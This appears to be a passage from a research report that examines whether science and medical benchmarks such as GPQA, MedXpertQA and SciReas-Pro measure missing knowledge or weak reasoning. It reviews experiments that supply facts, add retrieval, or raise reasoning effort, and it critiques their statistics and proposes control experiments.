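Removing MedXpertQA reverses the gap. Recalculating from the published figures gives o4-mini about 81% on the remaining knowledge-heavy questions and 85% on the reasoning-heavy ones, and DeepSeek-R1 about 79% and 84%. The same imbalance probably explains some of HuatuoGPT-o1's 12-point gap. Within MedXpertQA, o4-mini did slightly better on the reasoning-heavy questions, while trainees preparing for medical licensing exams did slightly worse on the questions originally labeled as reasoning (42%, compared with 45% on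 the others).

Thapa and colleagues also tested how easily models could be misled. They started each model's answer with a wrong guess and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue. MedReason, another medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4% overall. It lost a larger proportion of its score on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge-heavy ones, which the team takes as a sign of brittle reasoning. But it lost 24 percentage points on reasoning-heavy questions and 27 on knowledge-heavy ones. The proportional loss was larger on reasoning-heavy questions mainly because the model started from a lower score on them.

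Other results suggest that the labels carry some information about reasoning, though not enough to determine what any single question requires. Zuo and colleagues compared models trained to reason at length with similar models without this training. An early version of QwQ-32B scored 4.7 points higher than its counterpart on reasoning questions and 2.6 points lower on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 14.0 points on reasoning questions, but also by 12.4 on the others. Thapa and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on extra reasoning-heavy questions raised its reasoning accuracy from 47.1% to 49.1%, while adding the same number of hard knowledge questions made no difference. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the two kinds of extra question worked almost equally well.

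### Why the result does not transfer to GPQA

The classifier labelled only 15 of 390 GPQA questions reasoning-heavy, but for several reasons this is not strong evidence that GPQA tests recall.

The 390 questions come from the biology part of GPQA, while about 90% of the Diamond subset is physics and chemistry. The total also seems too high, since the largest GPQA set has only 546 questions and biology is probably a small minority of them. Some questions may have been counted more than once.

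The classifier was also trained to recognize reasoning on medical exams, where it usually involves a patient with several symptoms. A short question about a genetic cross or a reaction mechanism has no patient and few findings to combine, even if its solution is long. The classifier could easily mislabel such a question as recall.

*HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from model scores. Earlier medical models did well on older medical sets but poorly on MMLU-Pro and GPQA's genetics and molecular biology questions. The paper suggests this may be because both sets also require stronger reasoning. This inference is weak too, because the questions might instead require facts that the older sets don't cover. Neither result does much to explain why a physicist fails a chemistry question.

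### Separate scales for facts, ideas and work

A two-way label has another problem, which even perfectly consistent labellers could not fix. Consider this invented question:

> In chickens, a dominant gene on the larger sex chromosome gives barred feathers, and birds without it are black. A barred cock with one copy of the gene mates with a black hen. A breeder picks one of their barred chicks at random and later mates it with a black bird. What is the chance that the first daughter of this second pair is barred?

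The answer is a quarter. In birds, males have two copies of the larger sex chromosome and females have one, so a daughter gets hers from her father. The barred chick is equally likely to be male or female. A male would pass barring to half of his daughters, and a female to none of hers.

Under Thapa and colleagues' guidelines, this question is reasoning-heavy because it takes several steps. But a physicist who assumes that chickens inherit sex chromosomes as humans do will reason correctly from that assumption and wrongly answer a half. Given that one fact about birds, the physicist would probably get it right, so the question is recall-bound for them despite its label. A web search would supply the fact, but the physicist has no reason to suspect that it is missing.

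Separate scales can keep this information. FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses three. The reference site systems-analysis.ru reports that each problem's author estimates the background knowledge a solver needs, the difficulty of finding the key idea (creative insight), and the time needed to carry that idea through to an answer (execution). The insight scale also covers choosing the right approach, which the novices in Chi and colleagues' study often failed to do.

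The next table scores the chicken question and the earlier nickel and block questions from 0 to 5 under each of these three headings. The scores are rough judgements for illustration.

| Question | Two-way label | Background | Finding the approach | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel and soybeans | Knowledge | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Colliding blocks | Reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Barred chickens | Reasoning | 3 | 1 | 2 |

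The block and chicken questions have the same two-way label, but the scales show that an outsider is more likely to need help with facts on the chicken question. The scales also show that an outsider who is given the fact for the chicken question still has some work to do, which isn't true of the nickel question.

FrontierMath's better-known measures of difficulty combine all three scales. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says a typical problem would take a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest would take several days. One contributor, writing in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), places Tiers 1 to 3 at advanced undergraduate and beginning graduate level, and describes Tier 4 problems as ones that a professional mathematician might work on or give to an advanced postdoc. Neither description distinguishes a problem that takes a day because the calculation is long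 from one that takes a day because the key idea is hard to find.

The three estimates are more informative, but they are still opinions. Epoch AI asks expert reviewers to assess the difficulty ratings as well as the correctness of each problem. Those reviewers missed many errors in the problems. A second review of a small sample suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correction, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together about 42% of the original 350. Errors in the ratings are probably harder to find than wrong answers, because nobody can prove that an estimate of creative insight is too low.

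### The ADeLe demand scales

Zhou and colleagues developed a much broader set of scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Their collection of scored questions, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), covers both knowledge and cognitive demands. As *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) summarises it, each question gets a level on 18 scales. Zero means the demand is negligible, and "5+" means it exceeds the highest level the written criteria describe. The first version contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 scores.

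The levels are meant to be absolute, so a question that requires level 4 knowledge should stay at level 4 even after new models find it easy. A label such as "hard for current models" soon goes out of date. Researchers can plot the levels for a whole set to see whether it tests what its makers intended. If a supposed reasoning test had high levels on the knowledge scales, a low score might reflect missing facts. Zhou and colleagues also use the levels to predict whether a model will succeed on questions it hasn't tried, which makes the scales easier to test than a two-way label. If the scales left out an important demand, the predictions should be less accurate.

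Even if the predictions were good, each scale might not measure what its name suggests. If questions that require rare facts also tend to require long reasoning, a predictor could do well by using either scale as a proxy for both.

ADeLe's levels describe what a fully competent solver would need, which makes them consistent but ties them to one imagined solver. The medical labels have a similar limitation, since both prompts told the labelling model to act as an experienced doctor. An overseer may have to work out what such a doctor would recognise immediately. Researchers could adapt the scales for overseers by listing the facts and methods that a question requires and comparing them with what a given non-expert knows.

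### Disabling parts of a model

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, avoid asking anyone to judge individual questions. They define ten abilities, including long-term knowledge recall, deductive reasoning and quantitative reasoning, and use o4-mini to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For every ability, they then:

1. estimate how much each of a model's weights contributes to its performance on the 2,000 questions;
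2. set the most important 1.024% of the weights in certain layers to zero;
3. run the damaged model on ordinary benchmarks and measure how much its score falls.

They report the fall as a share of the model's original advantage over guessing:

impact = (original score − score after disabling) ÷ (original score − chance score)

For example, if a model drops from 70% to 55% on a test with four options, the impact is 15 ÷ 45, or about 0.33. A negative value means the model improved after losing the weights.

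The results often do not match what the benchmarks are known for testing. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, scores on the school mathematics set GSM8K depended most on the weights for knowledge recall and for understanding relationships between things in a passage, and only moderately on those for quantitative reasoning. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, depended more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction.

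GSM8K is not recall-bound, because its problems require only facts that anyone who can read them knows, such as what apples and prices are. The weights that matter for answering factual questions may also store the meanings of ordinary words, which are needed to solve any word problem. The method can show that a model uses certain weights, but not that a person who fails the same question lacks the corresponding knowledge.

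None of the ten benchmarks is at graduate level, and the three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, may be too weak for harder benchmarks. In Thapa and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 13.6% on MedXpertQA, only 3.6 points above chance. A one-point drop there would count as an impact of 0.28, almost as much as a 15-point drop in the example above. Small random changes could therefore look like dependence on an ability. The method would be more useful for GPQA if the model tested could answer most of the questions correctly.

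### The routes that written solutions leave out

Labelers often rely on a written solution, as GPT-4o did for MedXpertQA. A solution normally contains only the steps that worked. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search through intermediate ideas, in which each result affects what the solver tries next and when the search stops. By this definition, most of the reasoning may be in attempts that the solution omits.

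Suppose a solution has five steps, and at each step a non-expert sees three plausible methods. If a bad choice is obvious at once, the non-expert will need at most 15 attempts. If bad choices only become apparent at the end, the non-expert may have to try as many as 243 routes. An expert who recognises the right method each time takes five steps. The written solution looks the same in all three cases, so a labeller who counts its steps will underestimate the reasoning a non-expert needs.

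FrontierMath's estimate of creative insight is meant to include this search. But the estimate comes from the problem's author, who probably built the problem around the key idea and may find it hard to imagine missing it. A reviewer who has read the solution has a similar difficulty.

A record of someone attempting the question would be better evidence than the solution. Nwadike and colleagues recommend evaluating AI models by the intermediate steps they write out, which can include false starts. Researchers could also ask non-experts to think aloud, and note whether they stopped because they lacked a fact, chose the wrong method or made a mistake in a long calculation. This would take far more time than running a classifier over 12,609 questions, but researchers could begin with a small random sample and use it to check the classifier's labels.

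## Tests that supply the missing facts

Researchers can run the handover test instead of labelling questions, supplying the missing facts and counting how many wrong answers become correct. Errors that persist have some other cause, which may or may not be weak reasoning.

### How KRUX works

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, built a version of this test for AI models, which they call KRUX. They ran it on GPQA and two other science sets. It has four steps:

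1. DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model, answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. R1 then goes through that reasoning and lists the facts in it. Each one, called a *knowledge ingredient*, must make sense on its own, apply beyond the question and leave out the question's particular details.
3. The researchers check a sample of the ingredients for leaked answers.
4. A weaker model gets the ingredients along with the question.

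In their conference slides, Li and colleagues illustrate this with a question from outside GPQA, about why an AC motor needs variable voltage when the supply frequency varies. One ingredient is that the motor's speed depends on the frequency and the number of magnetic poles. Another is that induction motors work best when the ratio of voltage to frequency stays constant. The answer is magnetic saturation, which neither ingredient mentions, so the solver still has to make that connection.

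The weaker models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ("Qwen" and "Llama" below). Li and colleagues also trained new versions of both on several hundred thousand examples of R1's reasoning. Some versions learned from mathematics problems, some from science questions and some from both.

### How much the facts helped

The table gives accuracy on GPQA's 448 main questions. Scores with R1's facts are averages over five random orderings of the ingredients.

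| Model | Without R1's facts | With R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, trained on mathematics and science reasoning | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama | 28.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, trained on mathematics and science reasoning | 39.4% | 54.7% |

The paper is unclear about what the left-hand scores for the trained versions measure. It describes 40.8% and 39.4% in one place as scores with no added facts, and in another as scores with facts from the models' own reasoning.

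Li and colleagues say that, in relative terms, R1's facts raised the original models' scores by at least 20% and put them at least 10% above those of the trained versions that didn't get the facts. On GPQA, Qwen gained 11.9 points, or 34% of its original score, and Llama gained 15.4 points, or 55%. With the facts, the original Qwen scored 5.6 points higher than its best trained version without them, and the original Llama scored 4.1 points higher. On a set of 448 questions, chance typically moves a score by about two points, so the gains over the original models are far too large to be due to chance.

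Li and colleagues conclude that retrieving the right knowledge is a key bottleneck for these models. That is fair, but most of the questions remained unsolved even with the facts supplied. After a correction for lucky guesses, Qwen could solve about 14% of the questions alone and 30% with the facts. On balance, a little under a fifth of the questions it had been failing were therefore recall-bound, since it could solve them once it had the facts. The share was just over a fifth for Llama and about a quarter for the two trained versions.

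Some of the remaining failures have causes other than difficult reasoning. When R1 gets a question wrong, its ingredients may be false or irrelevant, so the weaker model doesn't get the facts it needs. Some of GPQA's official answers may also be wrong. Both problems make the rescued share too low. The solvers were also small models that reason poorly. Given the same facts, the trained version of Qwen scored 7 points higher than the original, and the trained Llama 11 points higher, so better reasoning helped them use the facts on more questions. A physicist with a doctorate might answer even more questions correctly with those facts.

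### Checking for leaked answers

Li and colleagues read the ingredients from 100 samples of reasoning and found none that revealed a final answer or referred to the question's options. They also gave each original model the ingredients from its own reasoning. Qwen scored 34.2% with them and 35.3% without them, while Llama scored 29.1% with them and 28.1% without them.

This second check is useful because R1 also extracted the ingredients from the weaker models' reasoning. If R1 had been adding its own knowledge, the scores should have risen. The result also suggests that a longer prompt doesn't help by itself. But the check can't detect an ingredient that repeats the weaker model's conclusion, because a model that reads its earlier answer will probably give it again and get the same score.

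R1's ingredients probably don't often contain its answers. If they did, even a small model could have copied the answers and should have scored much higher than 47% and 44%.

### Facts the model already knew

Supplying a fact can correct a solver's answer even if the solver already knew the fact but failed to retrieve it. Li and colleagues tested for this with versions of Qwen and Llama trained only on mathematics. These versions scored higher on GPQA than the originals (39.5% for Qwen and 36.2% for Llama), although their training included no extra science.

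The researchers first took the ingredients from the trained models' reasoning and had a language model turn each into a multiple-choice question. The original Qwen answered 72.3% of these correctly and the trained version 73.0%. Llama's score fell from 70.9% to 68.9% after training. Training on mathematics therefore barely changed how many of the facts the models knew.

Li and colleagues then gave the original Qwen the ingredients from its trained version. It scored 36.9% on GPQA, compared with 34.2% with its own ingredients. They infer that training in reasoning helps a model bring out relevant knowledge it already has.

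The GPQA result is weak evidence for this. The difference is 2.7 points, or about 12 questions. The paper gives a spread of 0.9 points around the lower average and 1.75 around the higher one, so the two ranges meet at about 35.2%. Those spreads measure only how the score changes when the same facts appear in a different order, not how it would change with a different sample of questions. Qwen also scored 35.3% with no ingredients, so the trained version's facts raised its score by only 1.7 points.

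The results on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, are more convincing. Qwen's score rose from 59.0% with its own ingredients to 63.7% with those of its trained version, and Llama's rose from 47.7% to 53.9%. All spreads were below one point.

Experiments on simple factual questions support the same idea. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, collected the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned while reasoning about such questions. They deleted any statement that tied an answer to the question, then gave the rest back to the model with its reasoning switched off. Without reasoning, the model had given a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its own list of the other kings. The list worked as a reminder, since every name on it had come from the model itself.

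Gekhman and colleagues also tried meaningless filler of about the same length as the facts, which helped much less but still had some effect. When they replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated many times, accuracy on one set rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Researchers who compare facts only with an empty prompt could therefore attribute to the facts a gain that came from extra computation.

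*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models can recall 10–20% of the facts in its tests only if they reason first. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't retrieve facts from their own memory as well as they could by default, and that further training improves their retrieval.

A KRUX rescue therefore shows that the solver lacked access to a fact when it answered, but does not show that the solver had never learned it. The distinction probably matters less for people working outside their field. A physicist who fails a chemistry question may have forgotten some of the chemistry, but will never have studied most of it.

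### Search as a source of facts

Researchers can also supply facts by searching a collection of texts, which doesn't require a stronger model to solve the question first. For *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built CompactDS, a collection of about 380 billion words from web pages, books, academic papers and other sources. A program finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and inserts them before it.

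The next table shows four models' scores on GPQA's 448 main questions, with and without ten passages from CompactDS. The totals for the last three models are averages of the published physics, chemistry and biology scores, weighted by the number of questions in each subject.

| Model | No retrieval | With CompactDS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.9% | 37.9% |
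| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.2% | 57.2% |

The paper's abstract reports a relative gain of 14% on GPQA. In this table, Llama 3.1 8B gains 2.5 points, a relative gain of only about 8%. The abstract also describes the improvements as consistent across model sizes, but the largest model lost four points. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge in the text that GPQA was an exception for that model.

With the same method, Llama 3.1 8B improved much more on MMLU-Pro, gaining 13.3 points, from 39.8% to 53.1%. This suggests that the model can use retrieved text. Its small gains on GPQA fit the claim by GPQA's makers that a search isn't enough to answer the questions.

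On GPQA Diamond, the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ-32B rose from 58.1% to 63.1% with CompactDS, or ten more correct answers out of 198. The gain was the same with Google Search.

Leaked questions can inflate the gains from search. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.9% on the main GPQA set without search and 33.3% with Google Search. When Lyu and colleagues removed retrieved paragraphs that shared 13 consecutive words with the question, the score with search fell to 31.9%, so leaked text may have produced about 40% of the apparent gain.

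Different sources helped with different subjects. When Llama 3.1 8B could search only educational texts, its physics score rose from 26.7% to 35.3%. One version of Wikipedia raised its biology score from 47.4% to 53.8% but slightly lowered its physics score. Perhaps the biology questions depend more on facts found in an encyclopaedia, while the physics questions depend more on methods demonstrated in textbooks. The evidence is thin, because GPQA has only 78 biology questions, and a six-point rise is only five more correct answers. (Thapa and colleagues reported 390 biology questions, but they may have counted each one five times.) Lyu and colleagues also tried twelve sources, so a few would probably have done well by luck.

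### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

In 2026 Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview on the exam that Phan and colleagues introduced. According to a summary of the company's model card, the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a net gain equal to about 18% of the questions it had missed without tools.

Some of this gain may have come from easier or longer reasoning, so it may not equal the share of the model's failures that came from missing facts. Besides searching the web, the model could run code, which replaces long calculations, and could work through up to three million tokens (short pieces of text), condensing its notes as it went.

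Leaks are a problem for these tests too. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies and discussions of the exam, which may inflate scores. Anthropic blocked known sources of this kind, had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, check the records of every attempt, and counted any answer that came from such a source as wrong.

Other features of the exam reduce the gain from search. As Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) notes, the submission rules excluded searchable questions, so the facts for many recall-bound questions may be very hard to find online or not there at all. About 15% of the official answers in the public set are disputed, which also limits any improvement. *HLE-Verified* (2026) compares eight models on the original and corrected versions of the exam to measure how much such faults affect results.

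### Choosing the facts is part of the reasoning

Li and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 448 GPQA questions. It gained 15.4 points when given facts listed by R1, but only 2.5 when given passages from CompactDS. CompactDS may often have failed to find the right facts, but R1 had also worked through each question before listing any, so its list gave the weaker model guidance on which facts were worth considering.

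The main objection to KRUX is that this choice is part of the reasoning, as it was for the physics novices who knew a law but didn't see when to use it. The test may therefore count a reasoning failure as a lack of facts.

One of the paper's GPQA examples illustrates the problem. The question is which of four things plays no part in a certain process. R1's list has nine general statements, which together cover all four options and describe two of them as unrelated to the process or not directly involved in it. A reader who knows no biology could use the list to narrow the options to two. The list from Qwen's own reasoning is worse, because its last item is an explicit statement that the process doesn't involve one particular option. That comes very close to stating an answer, although the researchers' review of 100 samples found no leaks.

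The size of the gain also depends on which model extracts the ingredients. Li and colleagues repeated the GPQA test using Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking to extract ingredients from the same R1 reasoning. The gain over the score with a model's own ingredients fell from 13.0 to 8.5 points for the tested Qwen model and from 14.5 to 10.5 for Llama. The two extractors sometimes differ in what they list as facts. For a problem about converting cups to gallons, both listed the conversion rate, but Qwen3 added a warning that people often give the answer in the wrong unit, which is advice about solving the problem rather than knowledge of the world.

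Lyu and colleagues' retrieval experiments give some idea of how much selecting passages can help. In one, they had Llama 3.1 8B rate the retrieved passages for helpfulness and kept only the best. This raised its GPQA score from 32.4% to about 36%, although with 448 questions the difference could be due to chance. In another, on three easier question sets, they kept the three of 100 retrieved passages that most increased the model's estimated probability of the correct answer. The average score was 55.0% without retrieval, 63.0% with the best ordinary retrieval and 71.2% with this method, so using the correct answers to choose passages roughly doubled the gain. R1 didn't have the answer key, but on questions it solved, it chose its facts while working towards the right answer.

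Text from a model's reasoning can supply methods as well as facts. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026), models were given excerpts of reasoning about related problems, and GPT-5's score on one test rose from 86.7% to 91.7%. Full reasoning generally helped more than final answers alone, which the paper attributes to the intermediate steps. KRUX's ingredients are much shorter and more general than these excerpts, so they probably include less about how to solve a problem.

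The weaker model in KRUX still has to select some facts over others, because R1 lists every fact in its reasoning, including those from false starts. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the right facts may narrow the search for a solution, whether or not the model already knew them, and they treat their results as an upper bound on what missing knowledge explains.

The follow-up experiment by Li and colleagues fits the objection fairly well. Qwen had already learned most of the facts supplied by its mathematics-trained version, yet it did better when given them, so the improvement must have come largely from having relevant facts pointed out. Li and colleagues describe this as better recall, but a critic could equally call it better reasoning about what to recall.

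### A control for selection

Mixing R1's facts with true but irrelevant ones, the safeguard mentioned earlier, would also let researchers measure the effect of having to select the relevant facts. The facts needed for other GPQA questions in the same subject would be a convenient source, and they would be harder to rule out than facts from an unrelated subject.

The experiment would compare the same model's accuracy with:

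- no added facts;
- R1's facts alone;
- R1's facts mixed with 30 irrelevant ones;
- the same mixed list, with R1's facts marked as relevant;
- the 30 irrelevant facts alone.

The most informative comparison is between the marked and unmarked lists, because they contain the same facts and are almost the same length. If marking makes no difference, the model can find the relevant facts on its own, and its original gain came from having them. If most of the gain disappears with the unmarked list and returns with the marked one, most of it came from R1's selection of the facts. Suppose Llama scored 28% alone, 43% with the marked list and 33% with the unmarked one. About ten of the fifteen points would then come from selection.

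The marked list also helps separate difficulty in choosing facts from the confusion that long prompts can cause in small models. Lyu and colleagues found that GPQA scores fell sharply when they supplied more than ten passages, because the model began to return blank answers. Forty single-sentence facts would be much shorter, but if length still caused trouble, the score with the marked list would fall too. The list of irrelevant facts serves a similar purpose to Gekhman and colleagues' filler, since any gain from it can't come from the facts the question requires.

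A second test would separate new facts from reminders. Li and colleagues have a method for checking whether a model knows an ingredient, which they used on the lists from the mathematics-trained models. They could apply it to R1's lists, then give Qwen either only the facts it knows or only the ones it doesn't. If familiar facts helped about as much as unfamiliar ones, missing knowledge would be a poor explanation for Qwen's failures.

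Researchers could give the same lists to human non-experts and ask them which facts were new to them and which they knew but hadn't thought to use. A few dozen questions would be enough for a first attempt.

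## Tests that allow more reasoning

KRUX adds facts without changing a model's reasoning. Researchers can also keep the model and its stored knowledge fixed and change only how long it may reason. Many developers offer a setting for this, which OpenAI calls *reasoning effort*. If a model fails a question at low effort and answers it correctly at high effort without guessing, the facts it needed must have been in its memory both times.

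### How SciReas-Pro selects questions

Li and colleagues applied this idea in the same paper as KRUX. They first assembled SciReas from ten existing science sets, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SciBench, a set of college-level problems. Most of these sets divide their questions into topics or tasks. They read 20 questions from each candidate task and kept the task only if all 20 required both outside knowledge and several steps of reasoning, which left 75 of 111 tasks. To save money, they took at most 200 questions per task from four of the sets. The final set has 15,567 questions.

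Li and colleagues acknowledge that a solver who remembers the right fact can still answer some of these questions with little deduction. To find the others, they ran o3-mini and o4-mini on every question at low and high effort. They describe SciReas-Pro as the 1,260 questions that at least one model got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. They say high effort costs about 5.8 times as much as low effort, but their detailed results give that figure for o4-mini and 7.9 times for o3-mini.

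The paper illustrates the filter with a pair of chemistry questions. In the SciReas-Pro question, an impure sample of an unnamed metal reacts with oxygen from a decomposing potassium compound, and the solver must say how much carbon would turn the resulting oxide back into metal. The solver has to identify the metal from two hints, work out how much of the sample is metal, and follow the amounts through two reactions. The mass of the potassium compound is a distraction, because the compound releases about ten times as much oxygen as the metal can use.

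The filter left out the other question, about which of four molecules has a particular kind of symmetry. Li and colleagues describe answering it as recalling facts about each option and eliminating the wrong ones. This may understate the work, since a chemist who knows the definition might still have to picture each molecule and rotate it mentally.

The filter omits every question on which the models' results don't change between low and high effort. The models solve some of these at low effort and fail others even at high effort, perhaps because the reasoning is so long. SciReas-Pro therefore leaves out some of the hardest reasoning problems along with the simple recall questions. It also omits questions that take a person a long time but take o3-mini very little. The block question from the start of this report might well be one of them.

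Only 41 of GPQA's 448 main questions are in SciReas-Pro, but for these reasons that doesn't mean only 9% of GPQA is reasoning-bound. Chemistry supplies 31 of the 41, physics eight and biology two. The models may already have solved most of the physics questions at low effort, which could explain why physics didn't supply the most, as one might have expected it to.

### Questions that pass by luck

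A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. If its chance of success is p at both low and high effort, it will fail at low effort and succeed at high effort with probability p(1 − p). For a question with an even chance of success, this is 25%, although the extra reasoning made no difference. If a question passes the test when either of two models goes from failure to success, and their results are independent, the probability rises to 44%.

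Suppose a tenth of the SciReas questions were coin flips of this kind for both models. Chance alone would then put about 680 questions into SciReas-Pro, more than half of its total. If both models had to show the change, that number would fall to about 100.

It isn't clear how the researchers chose the questions in SciReas-Pro. They say they combined the two models' lists, but SciReas-Pro contains too few questions for that. On SciBench's 692 questions, o3-mini's score rose from 46.0% to 66.3%, so it must have gone from wrong to right on at least 140, yet SciReas-Pro contains only 40 SciBench questions. On GPQA, o3-mini gained about 47 questions, and SciReas-Pro contains only 41. The counts would fit a rule that kept only questions where both models went from wrong to right, but they might also fit some other filter that the paper doesn't describe.

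Some of the questions probably passed by luck. SciReas-Pro includes 21 from SciEval, where o3-mini's score fell by 0.4 points at high effort and o4-mini's rose by 0.4. With almost no net change, about as many questions must have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Luck should produce about equal numbers of changes in each direction, so researchers could estimate its effect across all of SciReas by comparing the two counts.

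Repeated runs would have dealt with the problem directly, but Li and colleagues report none. If they had run each setting five times, and kept a question only if the model failed at least four times at low effort and succeeded at least four times at high effort, a question with a 50% chance of success at both settings would have had about a 3.5% chance of being kept. A question on which extra effort raised the chance of success from 10% to 90% would have had an 84% chance.

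They did check the filter by comparing o3-mini's list with those of other models, and report, for example, 80% agreement with o4-mini on GPQA. This figure appears to include the many questions on which neither model improved, which makes high agreement easy to reach. If each model improved on a random 12% of questions, the two would still agree on about 79%.

In another check, GPT-4.1 compared unlabelled pairs of questions, one from SciReas-Pro and one from the rest of SciReas. It picked the SciReas-Pro question as needing more reasoning in 71% of pairs, and the paper gives a human figure of 78%. The filter therefore favours questions that seem to need more reasoning, with a fair number of exceptions.

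The paper compares models' wrong answers at low effort with their right answers at high effort. Human readers attributed 90% of a sample of 80 errors to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge, and GPT-4.1 gave the same explanation for 91%. But the human readers were the paper's authors, and GPT-4.1's prompt described the task as analysing failures on "reasoning-intensive questions". The comparison also can't rule out luck. If a model makes a slip on one run and avoids it on the next, a reader will correctly attribute the wrong answer to reasoning, even if the higher setting did not cause the improvement.

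### Wider gaps between settings

Tests on other models are more reassuring, because those models played no part in choosing the questions. High effort raised GPT-5's score by 3.0 points on SciReas and by 12.2 points on SciReas-Pro. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.35 points on SciReas and by 2.3 points on SciReas-Pro. SciReas-Pro contains 1,260 questions, so the gains there amount to 154 more correct answers for GPT-5 and 29 for Gemini. Gemini's gain is small enough that it might be due to chance.

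Any filter that removed very easy and very hard questions would produce part of this widening. Suppose GPT-5's results depended on effort for only a quarter of SciReas, and it always solved or always failed the rest. A 3-point gain overall would then be a 12-point gain on that quarter. The wider gap therefore suggests that SciReas-Pro has a larger share of questions of intermediate difficulty for GPT-5, but not necessarily that these questions require an unusual amount of reasoning.

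The next table shows the change in score from low to high effort for six models. OlympiadBench contains competition problems in mathematics and physics. The SciReas column gives each of the ten sets equal weight.

| Model | Cost of high effort | SciReas | GPQA | OlympiadBench | SciEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 7.9 times | +6.8 | +10.5 | +11.6 | −0.4 |
| o4-mini | 5.8 times | +4.1 | +5.2 | +9.2 | +0.4 |
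| o3 | 3.3 times | +2.2 | +4.5 | +4.5 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.3 times | +3.0 | +3.1 | +4.8 | −1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.1 times | +1.9 | +5.2 | +4.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.7 times | +0.4 | −0.6 | +2.1 | −1.3 |

On GPQA, o3-mini's gain from more reasoning equals 29% of the questions it missed at low effort. For the next four models in the table, the share is between 14% and 18%, and Gemini gained nothing. In the KRUX experiments, R1's facts fixed about a fifth of the failures of Qwen and Llama. Those two models are much weaker, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but neither more reasoning nor R1's facts fixed most of the failures.

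Researchers could learn more by testing both kinds of help on one model. They could run o3-mini on GPQA at low and high reasoning effort, each with and without R1's facts. If the two kinds of help together raised the score by much more than the sum of their separate gains, as in the toy formula, many questions must have required both a missing fact and a long inference. Neither test alone would have classified those questions correctly.

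### Mathematics and other subjects

Extra effort helps more when a question involves numbers. Li and colleagues sorted SciReas questions by whether they contained a standalone number, ignoring digits inside names such as H₂O, and found larger gains on the numerical ones. Numerical questions made up 64% of those they sorted but 93% of SciReas-Pro. The rule is crude, since it would count a question as mathematical if it gave a patient's age. But the result fits a finding they cite from Sprague and colleagues' *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), that writing out reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. That paper appeared in the same month as OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it offers little evidence about models trained to reason at length.

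Training on mathematical reasoning alone barely helped Qwen and Llama answer the 88 non-numerical questions in SciReas-Pro, even though the filter had selected them as reasoning problems. The original Qwen answered 11 correctly, the version trained on mathematical reasoning answered 12, and the version trained on scientific reasoning answered 21. For Llama, the figures were 12, 12 and 14, but the version trained on both kinds of reasoning answered 21.

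Scientific examples may have helped by supplying facts, or by teaching methods of inference that mathematics doesn't use. The improvement is uncertain in size because there were so few questions, but it gives some support to the earlier concern about GPQA's non-experts, that skill at reasoning in one field doesn't guarantee skill in another.

### Longer reasoning about plain facts

Reasoning can also help a model recall facts, as Gekhman and colleagues found, so a question might pass the SciReas-Pro filter because the extra reasoning improved the model's recall.

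Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested whether longer reasoning helps models answer factual questions. They gave 14 reasoning models three question sets without access to search. SimpleQA tests single facts, such as who won a particular award in a particular year. FACTS Parametric covers facts that ordinary users look up. FRAMES requires combining several facts, such as finding the year a painter died and then an album released that year. The researchers varied the length of reasoning with the developers' own settings or, for some open models, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop.

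For most models, longer reasoning didn't consistently raise accuracy. At high effort, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort but scored almost the same on all three sets. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but didn't improve further beyond that. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash were the main exceptions, gaining over 6 points on SimpleQA as their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Zhao and colleagues attribute these gains to the lowest limit, which often cut the models' reasoning short.

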